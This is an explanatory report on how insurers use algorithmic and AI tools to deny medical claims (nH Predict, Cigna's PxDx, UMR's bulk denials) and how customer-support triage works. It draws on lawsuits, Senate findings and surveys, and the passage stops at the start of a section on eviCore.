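# AI in insurance claim denial and customer-support triage: how it works, whom it harms and who answers for it

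## How claims and support requests are handled, and where AI enters

An insurance claim is a request for an insurer to pay for a loss or a service under a policy. A support request is a customer's request for a company to fix or explain something, such as a missing parcel, a double charge or a locked account. Both arrive in numbers too large for staff to read one at a time, so companies have sorted them with software for decades. Newer software also drafts requests, reads files, estimates outcomes, approves payments and answers customers, sometimes with no employee involved. When it makes a mistake, a patient may go without treatment or pay for it out of savings, and a customer may lose a refund or act on a false answer.

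Most of the documented insurance evidence is American and concerns health cover, where patients often need the insurer's agreement before treatment starts.

### One medical claim, from request to appeal

Suppose a 78-year-old woman has had surgery for a broken hip, and her hospital doctor wants her to go to a skilled nursing facility, a common form of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay). Her insurer requires prior authorization, which means it decides whether to pay before the care begins. The doctor orders the transfer, and hospital staff prepare the request using her diagnosis, her notes and the billing code for the service. Insurers have no direct access to patients' records, so they rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. Hospitals can already use software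 to help prepare requests. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, cites a case study in which generative AI cut the time needed to draft a request letter for orthopedic surgery from one to two hours to 10 minutes.

The request then goes to the insurer or to a contractor that reviews requests for it. Software may turn a faxed form into searchable data, check whether the service needs authorization, compare the file with clinical criteria, and either approve the request or send it to a nurse or doctor. The insurer can approve the request, ask for more documents, approve less than the doctor asked for, or refuse. Some refusals are for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form, a facility outside the plan's network, or a service the plan does not cover. Others are based on medical necessity, the standard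 in a policy or law that care must meet before the insurer will pay.

If the insurer approves the stay, it asks for fresh notes while the woman is in the facility and decides whether to keep paying, which is called concurrent review. For this review, some Medicare Advantage plans have used nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care. After she goes home, the facility sends its bill, and the insurer decides whether to pay and how much. Software does much of this work too. Cigna's PxDx, for example, compares procedures with lists of accepted diagnoses. Utilization review is the general name for an insurer's checks on medical necessity before, during or after treatment.

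If the insurer refuses at any of these points, it sends a denial notice. A federal rule taking effect in stages during 2026 and 2027 requires Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and Marketplace plans to give the provider a specific reason for the denial, though it does not yet cover prescription drugs. The patient or her doctor can then appeal, first to the insurer and later, in most cases, to an outside body. The levels of appeal and the deadlines depend on the patient's coverage. Predictive tools can also flag the denials that an appeal is most likely to overturn, and language models can draft the appeal letter.

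Regulators set time limits, audit plans and investigate complaints, but they do not normally decide individual requests. A patient's employer may also have a role in the decision without the patient knowing it, because many employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process them.

### Why the type of cover matters

Two patients whose cards name the same insurer can have different rights. The table follows the division in KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a health policy nonprofit.

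| Type of cover | Who pays for care | Main rules on denials | Main overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A private plan, with federal money | Federal Medicare rules; a health professional must review denials based on medical necessity | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) |
| Employer plan, self-funded | The employer | ERISA | US Department of Labor |
| Employer plan, insured | An insurer, from premiums | ERISA and state insurance law | Department of Labor and state insurance departments |
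| Individual plan | An insurer, from premiums | Affordable Care Act minimum standards and state insurance law | State insurance departments, with federal oversight |
| Medicaid | State and federal governments, often through private plans | Federal Medicaid rules and state contracts | State Medicaid agencies and CMS |

ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans, makes the largest difference. It displaces (or "preempts") much state insurance law and limits what members can recover. Most workers with coverage through a job belong to self-funded plans, so a state law that requires a doctor to review every automated denial may not protect them, as KFF points out. In Medicaid, federal rules for private managed care plans require "an individual" with suitable expertise to decide on denials, but MACPAC found no equivalent requirement where the state pays providers directly. Traditional Medicare,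 which the government runs itself, long made little use of prior authorization, but it is now testing AI for certain services in six states through a pilot program called WISeR.

### One support request, from arrival to closure

A support request has fewer formal stages. Suppose a customer's order shows as delivered but never came, and he describes the problem in a chat window. The company's system creates a ticket, a record that links his message to his account and order. Software then triages the ticket, which means it labels it by subject and urgency and assigns it to a person or an automated system. A missing parcel is a common complaint, so the ticket probably goes to an automated agent, which looks up the order, searches the company's help pages and writes a reply. Some companies also let such an agent take actions such as issuing a refund up to a set amount.

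Software may escalate a request, meaning pass it to a person, because the customer asks, because its confidence in the answer is low, or because a rule sends certain subjects, such as injuries, straight to staff. The ticket closes when the customer or an employee marks it as solved, or when the customer has not replied for some days. Closing tickets after silence affects any statistic about automated support, because companies call a request "deflected" when it ends without a human agent, whether the customer found the answer or gave up.

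Customer support has no equivalent of the denial notice, and outside regulated industries there is seldom an independent body to appeal to. Access to a person therefore serves much of the purpose that appeals serve in insurance. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI offer a way to reach a human agent, although half said the technology made their dealings easier. Salesforce, which sells support software, found in its *State of Service* survey that 77% of companies with customer-facing AI let customers ask for a person at any point.

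### Three kinds of software under one name

In public debate, "AI" refers to programs that work in different ways. The oldest are fixed rules, which are if-then statements that people write in advance, such as "if the patient has this diagnosis, approve this test." The states and plans that MACPAC interviewed used these most. Developers train predictive models on thousands of past records. The model uses patterns in those records to produce a number for each new case, such as an expected length of stay or a probability of fraud. Language models take in and produce text. They summarize medical records, draft denial letters or reply to customers. Products often combine these types. For example, a language model may extract facts from a chart and pass them to a fixed rule.

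The kind of software affects who is to blame for an error and how anyone could prove it. People write and approve a fixed rule, and it produces the same result whenever the facts are the same. Anyone who obtains the rule can therefore show the mistake by reading it, and can show that it affected everyone in the same position. One advocate told MACPAC of a coding error in a state's algorithm that led to denials of care for large numbers of people. The rule can be hard to obtain because insurers and their contractors often cite intellectual property when they refuse to release it.

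Proving that a predictive model is at fault requires results from many patients, showing how often it erred, in which direction, and for whom, because the model contains no written rule that a critic could identify as wrong. An estimate of 17 days in a nursing facility may be a fair average for similar patients but badly wrong for a woman who lives alone on the third floor, and records rarely include such facts. The developer, the insurer that chose the tool, and the earlier reviewers whose decisions supplied the training data also share the blame. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that a model built on an insurer's past denials can treat old mistakes as correct answers.

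When a language model makes an error, the evidence is text, which can be lost. If a summary omits the one note that justified the treatment, a doctor who reads only the summary may sign the denial in good faith, and the file will show that a person made the decision. Proving the error requires the summary, the original record and some evidence of which documents the doctor opened. A chatbot's false answer is easier to prove, as long as the customer or the company kept the transcript.

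How AI is defined also affects what companies can claim publicly. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told members of Congress that AI is "never used for a denial," according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. The accuracy of such a statement depends partly on whether a fixed rule counts as AI. State laws in California, Illinois and Texas cover fixed rules, while those in Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI. State insurance regulators hold that an insurer's duties are the same whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor decides, according to *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Under that position, a patient still has to show what happened.

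### How widespread the tools are

Sixteen US states surveyed 93 health insurers between November 2024 and January 2025, and 84% reported using AI or machine learning, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2025), through which state regulators coordinate their work. Writers on insurance cite this figure more than any other. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* shows that it represents 78 companies using the technology for at least one purpose, such as marketing, fraud detection or claims review. The survey's definition included simple statistical models, as Humphreys (2025) stresses in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, but excluded fixed scorecards and recorded phone menus.

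Of 76 surveyed insurers that sell individual cover, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 had it in production. Only nine were using, planning or exploring AI to deny requests; four had it in production and five were still doing research. The survey's summary states that 12% of companies "use" AI to deny prior authorizations, but that figure includes the five still doing research.

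The share of insurers with any AI in prior authorization depends on which companies are counted. Of the 93 companies, 18 (19%) said they already had it in production. Humphreys gives 29%, which matches those 18 as a share of the companies left after excluding the ones that answered "not applicable". Mello and colleagues give 37%, which matches the share of all 93 if the 16 companies that expected to start within a year are added to the 18. The count of 18 is also hard to reconcile with another part of the same questionnaire, where 29 insurers reported having approval tools in production.

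None of these numbers shows how often AI contributes to a denial. The survey counted companies and algorithms, not decisions. In 54 of 84 responses, insurers reported that none of their algorithms ran without human intervention, but an algorithm that screens a million requests counts the same in that answer as one that screens ten. One respondent objected to the question for this reason, asking, "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" The survey also left out Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and self-funded employer plans. Plans and states told MACPAC that their tools only approve requests or refer them to a clinician, though one state reported automatic refusals for administrative reasons. These accounts are self-reported, and MACPAC found no study comparing denial rates with and without automation. Regulators have since written a common set of questions for examining insurers' AI.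 PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* describes the questions as a way to gather evidence rather than a new law.

Figures for customer support vary even more. Salesforce reports that 85% of service professionals work in organizations that use AI and 66% of service organizations use AI agents, up from 39% in 2025. The consultancy Roland Berger's *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026) found that 54% of respondents used AI in customer service, down from about 95% a year earlier, and attributes the fall to respondents' stricter view of what counts as AI.

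Official statistics are much lower. The US Census Bureau now asks businesses about their use of AI in 15 functions, including customer service (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). The bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function between November 2025 and January 2026. The third most common use was reported by 41% of those firms, and customer service was not in the top three, so at most about 7% of all US firms used AI for customer service. But most firms are small. Weighted by employment, the share using AI in any function rises from 18% to 32%, and it reaches 50% to 60% among very large firms in finance and information. A customer of a big bank or phone company is therefore far more likely to encounter an automated agent than the 7% figure suggests.

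### The accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when a decision harms someone and nobody has to explain it, correct it or pay for it. Such gaps also occur without automation, because human reviewers make errors that patients never manage to challenge. Whether a gap exists in a given case depends on the answers to three questions.

The hip patient needs to know whether a doctor judged her case or the insurer relied on a score, but she may not be told. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, and that only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients.

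The two cases differ in how soon a wrong decision must be corrected. If the insurer stops paying on a Friday and the family cannot pay the daily rate, she loses weeks of rehabilitation that a successful appeal a month later cannot restore. The customer with the missing parcel can wait longer, but must get past the automated agent before the refund period ends.

It can be hard for an injured person to make anyone else pay for the error. Under ERISA, employers must act in their members' interest and monitor the companies they hire, yet KFF found that members had not so far won a case against an employer for failing in that duty over a health plan. But when the Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without judging each patient's medical need, the settlement set up a fund to compensate members. A customer who loses $60 to a chatbot's mistake can in principle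 sue, but the refund will usually not be worth the effort.

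## Predicting a patient's length of stay: the nH Predict tool

nH Predict estimates when a patient will leave a skilled nursing facility, and her insurer may already have that estimate when she enters. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion. naviHealth also works for UnitedHealthcare's competitors and has had a contract with Humana since 2017.

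Much of the public evidence about the tool comes from three sources: an ongoing lawsuit by patients and their families against UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, internal company documents published by a Senate subcommittee, and former employees' accounts, reported in 2023 by the health news outlet STAT. UnitedHealth contests parts of all three.

### From patient data to a number of days

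In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Gene Lokken's estate and seven other plaintiffs state that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, which naviHealth compiled over years of work with care providers. Their description of the inputs comes from STAT. UnitedHealth denies the paragraph containing this description in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. That paragraph also accuses the company of using the tool to set when payment stops, and UnitedHealth denied the whole paragraph, so its answer does not show whether it disputes the list of inputs.

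UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in February, lists the tool's outputs: an estimated length of stay, the physical progress the patient can expect, the intensity of therapy, the risk of a return to hospital, the help the patient will need after discharge, and where similar patients went next.

One completed form is public. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes the form, which was for a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on June 3, 2019. It projects 16.6 days of care, citing "similar patients." The patient's lawyer said naviHealth issued a denial on day 17. According to UnitedHealth, naviHealth did not begin working for UnitedHealthcare until July 2019, so another insurer was probably paying for this stay.

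The software's method for getting from similar patients to 16.6 days is undocumented. It may average the stays of the closest matches, or apply an equation fitted to the whole database. The lawsuit may not reveal the method. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and what its developers wanted it to achieve, but not its data, rules or source code (*Order*, 2026).

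### From the number to the notice

In its February memorandum, supported by declarations from two witnesses, UnitedHealth describes the remaining steps. A care coordinator, who is a nurse, physical therapist or other licensed professional, follows the patient through the stay. The coordinator uses the prediction to plan the discharge, for instance by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment, and to help set the dates for reviewing whether coverage should continue. On a review date, the coordinator collects notes from the facility, then either authorizes more days or, lacking the authority to deny care, refers the case to a medical director, who is a licensed physician.

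The medical director decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's standard, which requires a daily need for skilled nursing or rehabilitation that in practice only a nursing facility can provide. If the director decides that the patient no longer meets it, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage with the date payment will end. The warning can be short. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, alleges that she learned on September 14, 2023 that her coverage would stop on September 16.

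On this account, nH Predict's early estimate of the discharge date gives families time to fit a grab rail or find a carer. UnitedHealth states that only physicians make adverse decisions, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually without relying on the tool. naviHealth employs about 122 medical directors, who receive eight to twelve weeks of training, and about 2,000 care coordinators. The company adds that it does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy, or for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs over long periods. The District Court accepted this last point because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence against it.

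The memorandum also states that care coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of their prior authorization reviews since May 2023. This implies that they used it in those reviews before then, though UnitedHealth maintains that its doctors never relied on it to deny a request.

The dispute is over what happens between the prediction and the doctor's decision. The plaintiffs allege that the prediction effectively decides the case. UnitedHealth's own description is also consistent with a weaker influence, because the prediction helps determine when anyone reviews whether coverage should end. A patient whose file goes to a doctor on day 17 can lose coverage then, while a patient with the same condition whose next review is on day 24 keeps it for at least another week. The company's filing documents that the tool is used in scheduling, but it is an inference that the schedule changes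 how much care patients receive.

### Gene Lokken's care

Lokken was 91 and living in Wisconsin when, according to his estate, he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth admits that he went into the hospital that month, that his records show the fractures, and that he then moved to a nursing facility as a hospice resident. The estate alleges that he was weak and in constant pain at first but began to improve after a month without physical activity. It also alleges that on June 24 an orthopedic doctor replaced his splint with a removable boot and allowed him to start putting weight on the leg. UnitedHealth says it lacks the knowledge to confirm this, which counts as a denial in US civil procedure.

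Both sides agree that Lokken had physical therapy in early July and that his plan paid for his care from July 1 to July 20. The estate quotes the insurer as saying it stopped paying because more days in the facility were "not medically necessary" and "a safe discharge plan has been recommended." His therapist's notes recorded reduced mobility and "Paralysis/Weakness," according to the complaint, which alleges that the insurer did not review them. UnitedHealth denies that allegation.

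The family appealed. The estate alleges that a letter of about August 1 rejected the appeal on the ground that Lokken had no acute medical problems, could feed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. UnitedHealth confirms that appeals were submitted on his behalf and that it did not cover the later services. The estate says those services cost $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in the facility on July 17, 2023, or roughly $150,000 in all. UnitedHealth says it does not know what the family paid.

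The complaint's account of Lokken's care includes no nH Predict estimate, so readers can't tell whether July 20 was the predicted date, a review date the coordinator chose, or the day a doctor independently concluded that he could leave. To find out, the court would need his prediction sheet, his review schedule and some record of what the medical director read.

### How an accurate average can give one patient the wrong date

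Lokken's recovery was unusual because his covered rehabilitation began eight weeks after the fall and followed a period in hospice care. A program that matched him with past patients by age and diagnosis would probably find few with a similar history. This problem also affects patients with more typical recoveries.

In an invented example, ten patients look identical in the insurer's data but need 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 20, 25 and 38 days of care. A model that predicts 17 days for each of them matches the group's average exactly but is right about only one patient. Statisticians would write each patient's need as Y = m(x) + e, where m(x) is the average for people with the recorded characteristics x, and e is the patient's difference from that average. Across the group e averages zero, but here it ranges from -9 to +21 days.

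Although these differences cancel out in the average, their effects on patients do not. If coverage ended on day 17 for everyone, the six people who recover sooner would gain nothing from the extra days, while the three who need longer would lose 32 days of care between them. Data on six million past patients can make m(x) very precise, but e shrinks only if the data include whatever makes this patient different, such as an infection, confusion at night or a spouse who cannot lift her.

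The average may also be too low if the database includes stays that insurers ended too early. The plaintiffs' widely quoted "90% error rate" refers to successful appeals. It does not compare predicted stays with the care patients turned out to need, so it does not measure either problem.

How much harm the spread causes depends on how freely staff can depart from the prediction. STAT reported in November 2023 that internal documents set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict had projected. The *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (Länsförsäkringar Fondförvaltning and the Employees' Retirement System of the State of Rhode Island, 2026), in which two shareholders sue UnitedHealth's directors and officers, repeats the report. By this account, managers told staff to follow the algorithm precisely, and former employees said they could lose their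 jobs for missing the target, while the company publicly called the tool a "guidepost." UnitedHealth denies the patients' allegation about the target. The patients, the shareholders and the Senate subcommittee all rely on STAT for this point, so their documents do not independently confirm it.

One percent of 17 days is about four hours, so a target of that kind makes sense only as an average over many patients. Across several thousand patients, an accurate model would come close to the average without anyone shortening a stay. But if an employee handled only 100 patients, whose needs varied as much as those of the ten above, the patients' average stay would typically differ from the prediction by about 0.9 of a day, or 5%. The employee could keep the difference within 1% only by luck or by moving discharge dates. It therefore matters whether the company measured individual employees or whole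 divisions. The District Court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017, which could show whether the target existed and to whom it applied.

### What the Senate investigation found

The subcommittee's majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. Together the three covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care barely rose, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the change did not show in the totals that insurers had to report to regulators. These figures count initial refusals to authorize care, not decisions to end a stay already under way, like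 the one in Lokken's case.

UnitedHealthcare was introducing several kinds of automation in this period. In March 2021 an internal committee heard about a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those it would hold for staff. In early testing, reviews were faster and denials increased. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original review had missed. If that is true, the model was correcting errors. The subcommittee notes that clinicians still made the denials, but that they denied requests at a higher rate when they used the technology. The committee tentatively approved the model in May, at a meeting where members also worried about the cost of growing manual review in the Medicare Advantage division. In April it had already approved another tool, which pointed reviewers to the important evidence in a file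 and saved six to ten minutes per request.

According to notes beneath a slide in a company presentation from January 2022, while the patient is still in hospital, a care coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement after discharge. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong insofar as it suggested the algorithm made decisions about admission. In December 2022, a working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. According to an email, the aim was to make the correct decision early. The subcommittee's staff suspected that the company cared more about denials likely to be appealed than about wrongful denials in general, but the emails are consistent with either reading.

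CVS's documents show how a program that can only approve requests may still affect who gets care. In 2019 the company tested a model for hospital and post-acute admissions at two settings. The more generous setting approved 2.1% of requests by "mistake," meaning that CVS staff would have denied them, and produced a net loss of more than $400,000. The stricter setting approved 1.5% by mistake and saved about $3.6 million. Even at the stricter setting, the mistake rate was 5.2% for post-acute requests, compared with 0.5% for acute hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving only 2% of Medicare Advantage post-acute admissions and leaving the rest to human reviewers. CVS didn't start using the model until May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities. From 2021 to 2023 it also used an AI product called Post-Acute Analytics to monitor patients in these facilities and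 reduce spending on them. CVS told the subcommittee that its automated tools could not issue final denials, although reviewers could see the tools' recommendations.

The investigators did not establish how far predictive software contributed to denials at Humana, but they found training sessions that could encourage denials without an algorithm. In November and December 2021, more than 100 reviewers attended presentations that stressed the cost of long-term acute care hospitals and suggested ways to explain denials to doctors. Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022. That comparison exaggerates the change, because Humana had suspended some reviews during the pandemic and the 2019 rate was already 57.3%.

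### Did the tool cause the increase?

Denials at UnitedHealthcare rose while naviHealth was taking over its post-acute care, and the subcommittee emphasizes the ninefold rise for skilled nursing facilities. The denial rates for all three insurers, listed in the subcommittee's appendix, make it less clear that naviHealth explains the increase.

| Type of facility | UnitedHealthcare, 2019 to 2022 | Humana, 2019 to 2022 | CVS, 2019 to 2022 |
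|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% to 12.6% | 7.1% to 6.3% | 18.8% to 19.7% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 43.6% to 71.4% | 55.4% to 51.3% | 39.3% to 48.1% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% to 83.7% | 57.3% to 61.4% | 61.7% to 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose by 28 percentage points for rehabilitation facilities and 30 points for long-term acute care hospitals, where the company says it does not use nH Predict. Multiplying the rates by the number of requests gives about 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019, with about 40% of the increase from those two settings. If the company's statement is correct, something else caused that part of the increase and may also have raised denials for skilled nursing facilities. That cause could be naviHealth's reviewers and policies, since naviHealth manages care in all three settings. But the January 2022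 slide calls for some caution about the company's statement, because a tool that coordinators used to choose a placement could also have influenced requests for rehabilitation hospitals.

Humana's figures are also evidence against a simple causal link between the tool and higher denial rates. Its contract with naviHealth covered the tool throughout the period, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities fell slightly. However, the figures begin in 2019, and the tool could have affected Humana's denials before then. UnitedHealthcare started with a far lower denial rate for these facilities than either competitor and finished between them, so it may simply have been abandoning an unusually lenient policy.

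The date naviHealth started is also uncertain. UnitedHealth states that naviHealth began this work in July 2019, which would make 2019 a poor baseline. The subcommittee calls 2022 the first full year and cites an agenda from March 2021 that described post-acute care as "moving" to naviHealth. A gradual transfer would fit both accounts. Federal pandemic rules also relaxed some admission requirements from March 2020 to May 2023, which may have changed the kinds of patients hospitals referred. UnitedHealthcare received 27% more requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 than in 2019.

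Separating these causes would require records of individual cases, showing the predicted stay, each review date, the patient's condition on that date, the reviewer, the policy in force and the decision. If the prediction drives decisions, denials should cluster around the predicted day even among patients whose notes show they still need daily skilled care. Clustering alone would not prove this, since an accurate prediction would also fall close to the day many patients are ready to leave. Independent doctors would have to judge from the files, without seeing the prediction, whether each patient still needed that care.

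Changes in the software would provide a stronger test. When naviHealth updates the model, patients with the same condition may receive different predictions before and after the update. If their coverage then ends on different days while reviewers and rules stay the same, the prediction is probably responsible. If plans adopted naviHealth's services at different times, researchers could also compare plans that had switched with those that had not. To separate the algorithm's effect from the contractor's, they would need requests that naviHealth reviewed without nH Predict. According to UnitedHealth, coordinators stopped using the tool in prior authorization in May 2023, so skilled nursing requests after that date would qualify. A fall in skilled nursing denials at that point, with no similar fall for rehabilitation hospitals, would suggest that the tool had contributed to them. Researchers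 would have to allow for the end of the pandemic rules in the same month and for new Medicare coverage rules in January 2024.

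## Rules and scores that sort medical claims: PxDx, eviCore and UMR

nH Predict produces an estimate about a particular patient. Software can also lead to a denial without estimating what the patient needs, by comparing billing codes with a list or by choosing which requests a doctor has to look at.

### PxDx and the list of accepted diagnoses

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis," checks claims sent to Cigna after a test or treatment. The doctor's bill carries a code for the procedure and at least one code for the diagnosis, and Cigna lists the diagnoses it thinks justify each procedure. If the codes match, the software pays the claim. If they don't, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, who can reject it as not medically necessary.

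In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, too little time to open a file. The figures come from internal records, including a spreadsheet that tracked each doctor's cases. One doctor denied about 121,000 claims in the two months. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records.

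Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the design, told ProPublica that Cigna had been paying many small claims because reviewing them cost more than the bills. Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor read the file, cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, having until then paid every claim for it without review. It estimated in a company presentation that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denied claim. Denying those claims in the ordinary way would have cost more than it saved, but denying them under the rule was expected to save money, and Cigna added the test.

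Cigna (2023) replied in July that the media had misrepresented a process for paying doctors faster. In a fuller account, Cigna says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and issues denials that make up less than 1% of all claims. The company adds that patients have already had their care when PxDx checks a claim, and that doctors in its network should not bill them for the unpaid amount.

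These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 6% of checked claims end in denial, 300,000 denials in two months imply about 5 million checked claims, which is possible for a company whose plans cover 18 million people. PxDx can therefore pay most claims immediately and still produce 150,000 denials a month. The two sides agree on the size of the batches but disagree about what the doctor does with them. A former doctor described clicking through 50 denials in about 10 seconds. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* relayed the company's statement that a doctor receives no more than 50 claims at a time and reviews them individually.

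Cigna also says that PxDx uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence. A rule that compares two codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but the company is right that it is simple. The design does not require machine learning, and Cigna adopted it more than a decade before the reports.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test in the fall of 2021 because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which the test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although patients take the test to find out whether they have a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

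In a motion to dismiss a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna quoted Muney's view that the tool cheaply identified claims the company already had a right to deny, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. That argument works only if the tool's list of accepted diagnoses includes every good reason for a test. Cigna's own account suggests another problem, because it says the software will pay a denied claim if the doctor resubmits it with an updated diagnosis code. The new code sometimes corrects a clerical mistake, but the patient and the test are the same, so the outcome depends on how the doctor's office describes them.

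### UMR and denials in bulk

UMR processes medical claims for self-funded employer plans. It belongs to UnitedHealth Group and serves more than five million people, according to the US Department of Labor, which sued it in July 2023. UMR settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the account in the department's *Complaint* (2023) remains an allegation.

According to the complaint, UMR compared the diagnosis codes on emergency room bills for about 371 employer plans with one of two lists of emergencies, which the employers never saw. UMR paid if at least one code was on the list and otherwise denied the claim without considering anything else. Federal law instead sets a "prudent layperson" standard, which depends on whether someone with average medical knowledge could reasonably have thought that the symptoms needed immediate attention. A man who goes to the hospital with crushing chest pain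 and learns that he has acid reflux may well meet that standard, even though his final diagnosis may not be on a list of emergencies.

UMR handled urine drug screening more crudely. The department alleges that from August 2015 to August 2018 UMR denied every such claim, although the plans required it to judge whether each test was medically necessary. After finding that appeals had overturned 98% of its denials for emergency room screening, UMR began paying for screening in emergency rooms and urgent care centers but kept denying the rest. For four years it told patients in its notices that it did not consider the charges medically necessary, although the department says it had applied no medical standard. From October 2019 it told them that it had asked the provider for more information. It also did not tell patients that they could challenge an emergency room denial by telephone.

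The *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, entered in March 2025 according to Georgetown Law's docket, requires payments of at least $20.25 million. Each patient with an eligible drug-screening claim receives $68.85, and up to $103.27 more with proof of a larger payment. UMR must reprocess the emergency room claims of its current clients' members. Members of plans that have since left UMR can recover up to $353.22 per visit, but only if they send receipts or bank records within 165 days of the order, for visits that may have taken place years earlier. UMR stated that it no longer uses either practice and agreed to give the department 60 days' notice before reviving one. UnitedHealth told The Minnesota Star Tribune, for *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial* (2025), that the settlement concerned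 processes no longer in place.

Most of the money comes from the employers' plans, because the order lets UMR charge the payments to them. The plans would have owed the benefits if UMR had approved the claims. UMR pays the administrative costs and a penalty of 10% of the drug-screening payments, half the rate the department first assessed. Even if the entire $20.25 million went to drug screening, the penalty would be about $2 million.

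### What a diagnosis code leaves out

PxDx and UMR's emergency lists both use a code as a summary of the patient. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) uses an invented case to explain why this can turn a justified request into a denial. In the case, a doctor asks an insurer to approve a scan to rule out dangerous causes of a patient's chest discomfort. The insurer covers the scan if the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%.

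| Possible cause | Probability | Risk if this is the cause | Contribution to the patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (blocked blood flow to the heart) | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Tear in the main artery | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.57% |

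The patient's risk is the average of the separate risks, weighted by how likely each cause is: R = Σ qᵢrᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability of cause i and rᵢ is the risk for patients who have it. The result, 5.57%, is well above the threshold, so the insurer should approve the scan. But if the doctor's office enters only the code for the most likely diagnosis, reflux, the rule uses a risk of 0.1% and denies the request. That code omits the 30% chance of something dangerous, which was the reason for the scan.

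Sending two codes may not help. If the office lists reflux and muscle pain, and the insurer's software rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, the calculated risk is still 0.1%. Listing only the three dangerous causes would raise it to about 18%. A more general code, such as unspecified chest pain, avoids false reassurance but does not convey the 5.57% risk. Even an insurer that sees all five probabilities can make the wrong decision if it approves scans only when a dangerous cause is more likely than not.

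The calculation assumes that the probabilities are right and that the listed risks fit this patient, but someone who is already fainting may be in more danger than the usual patient with the same diagnosis. Because the numbers are hypothetical, they illustrate how a code-based rule can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does. Vitamin D testing and emergency care are plausible places to look for such failures, since doctors in both often start with a symptom and learn the diagnosis later.

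### eviCore's adjustable cut-off

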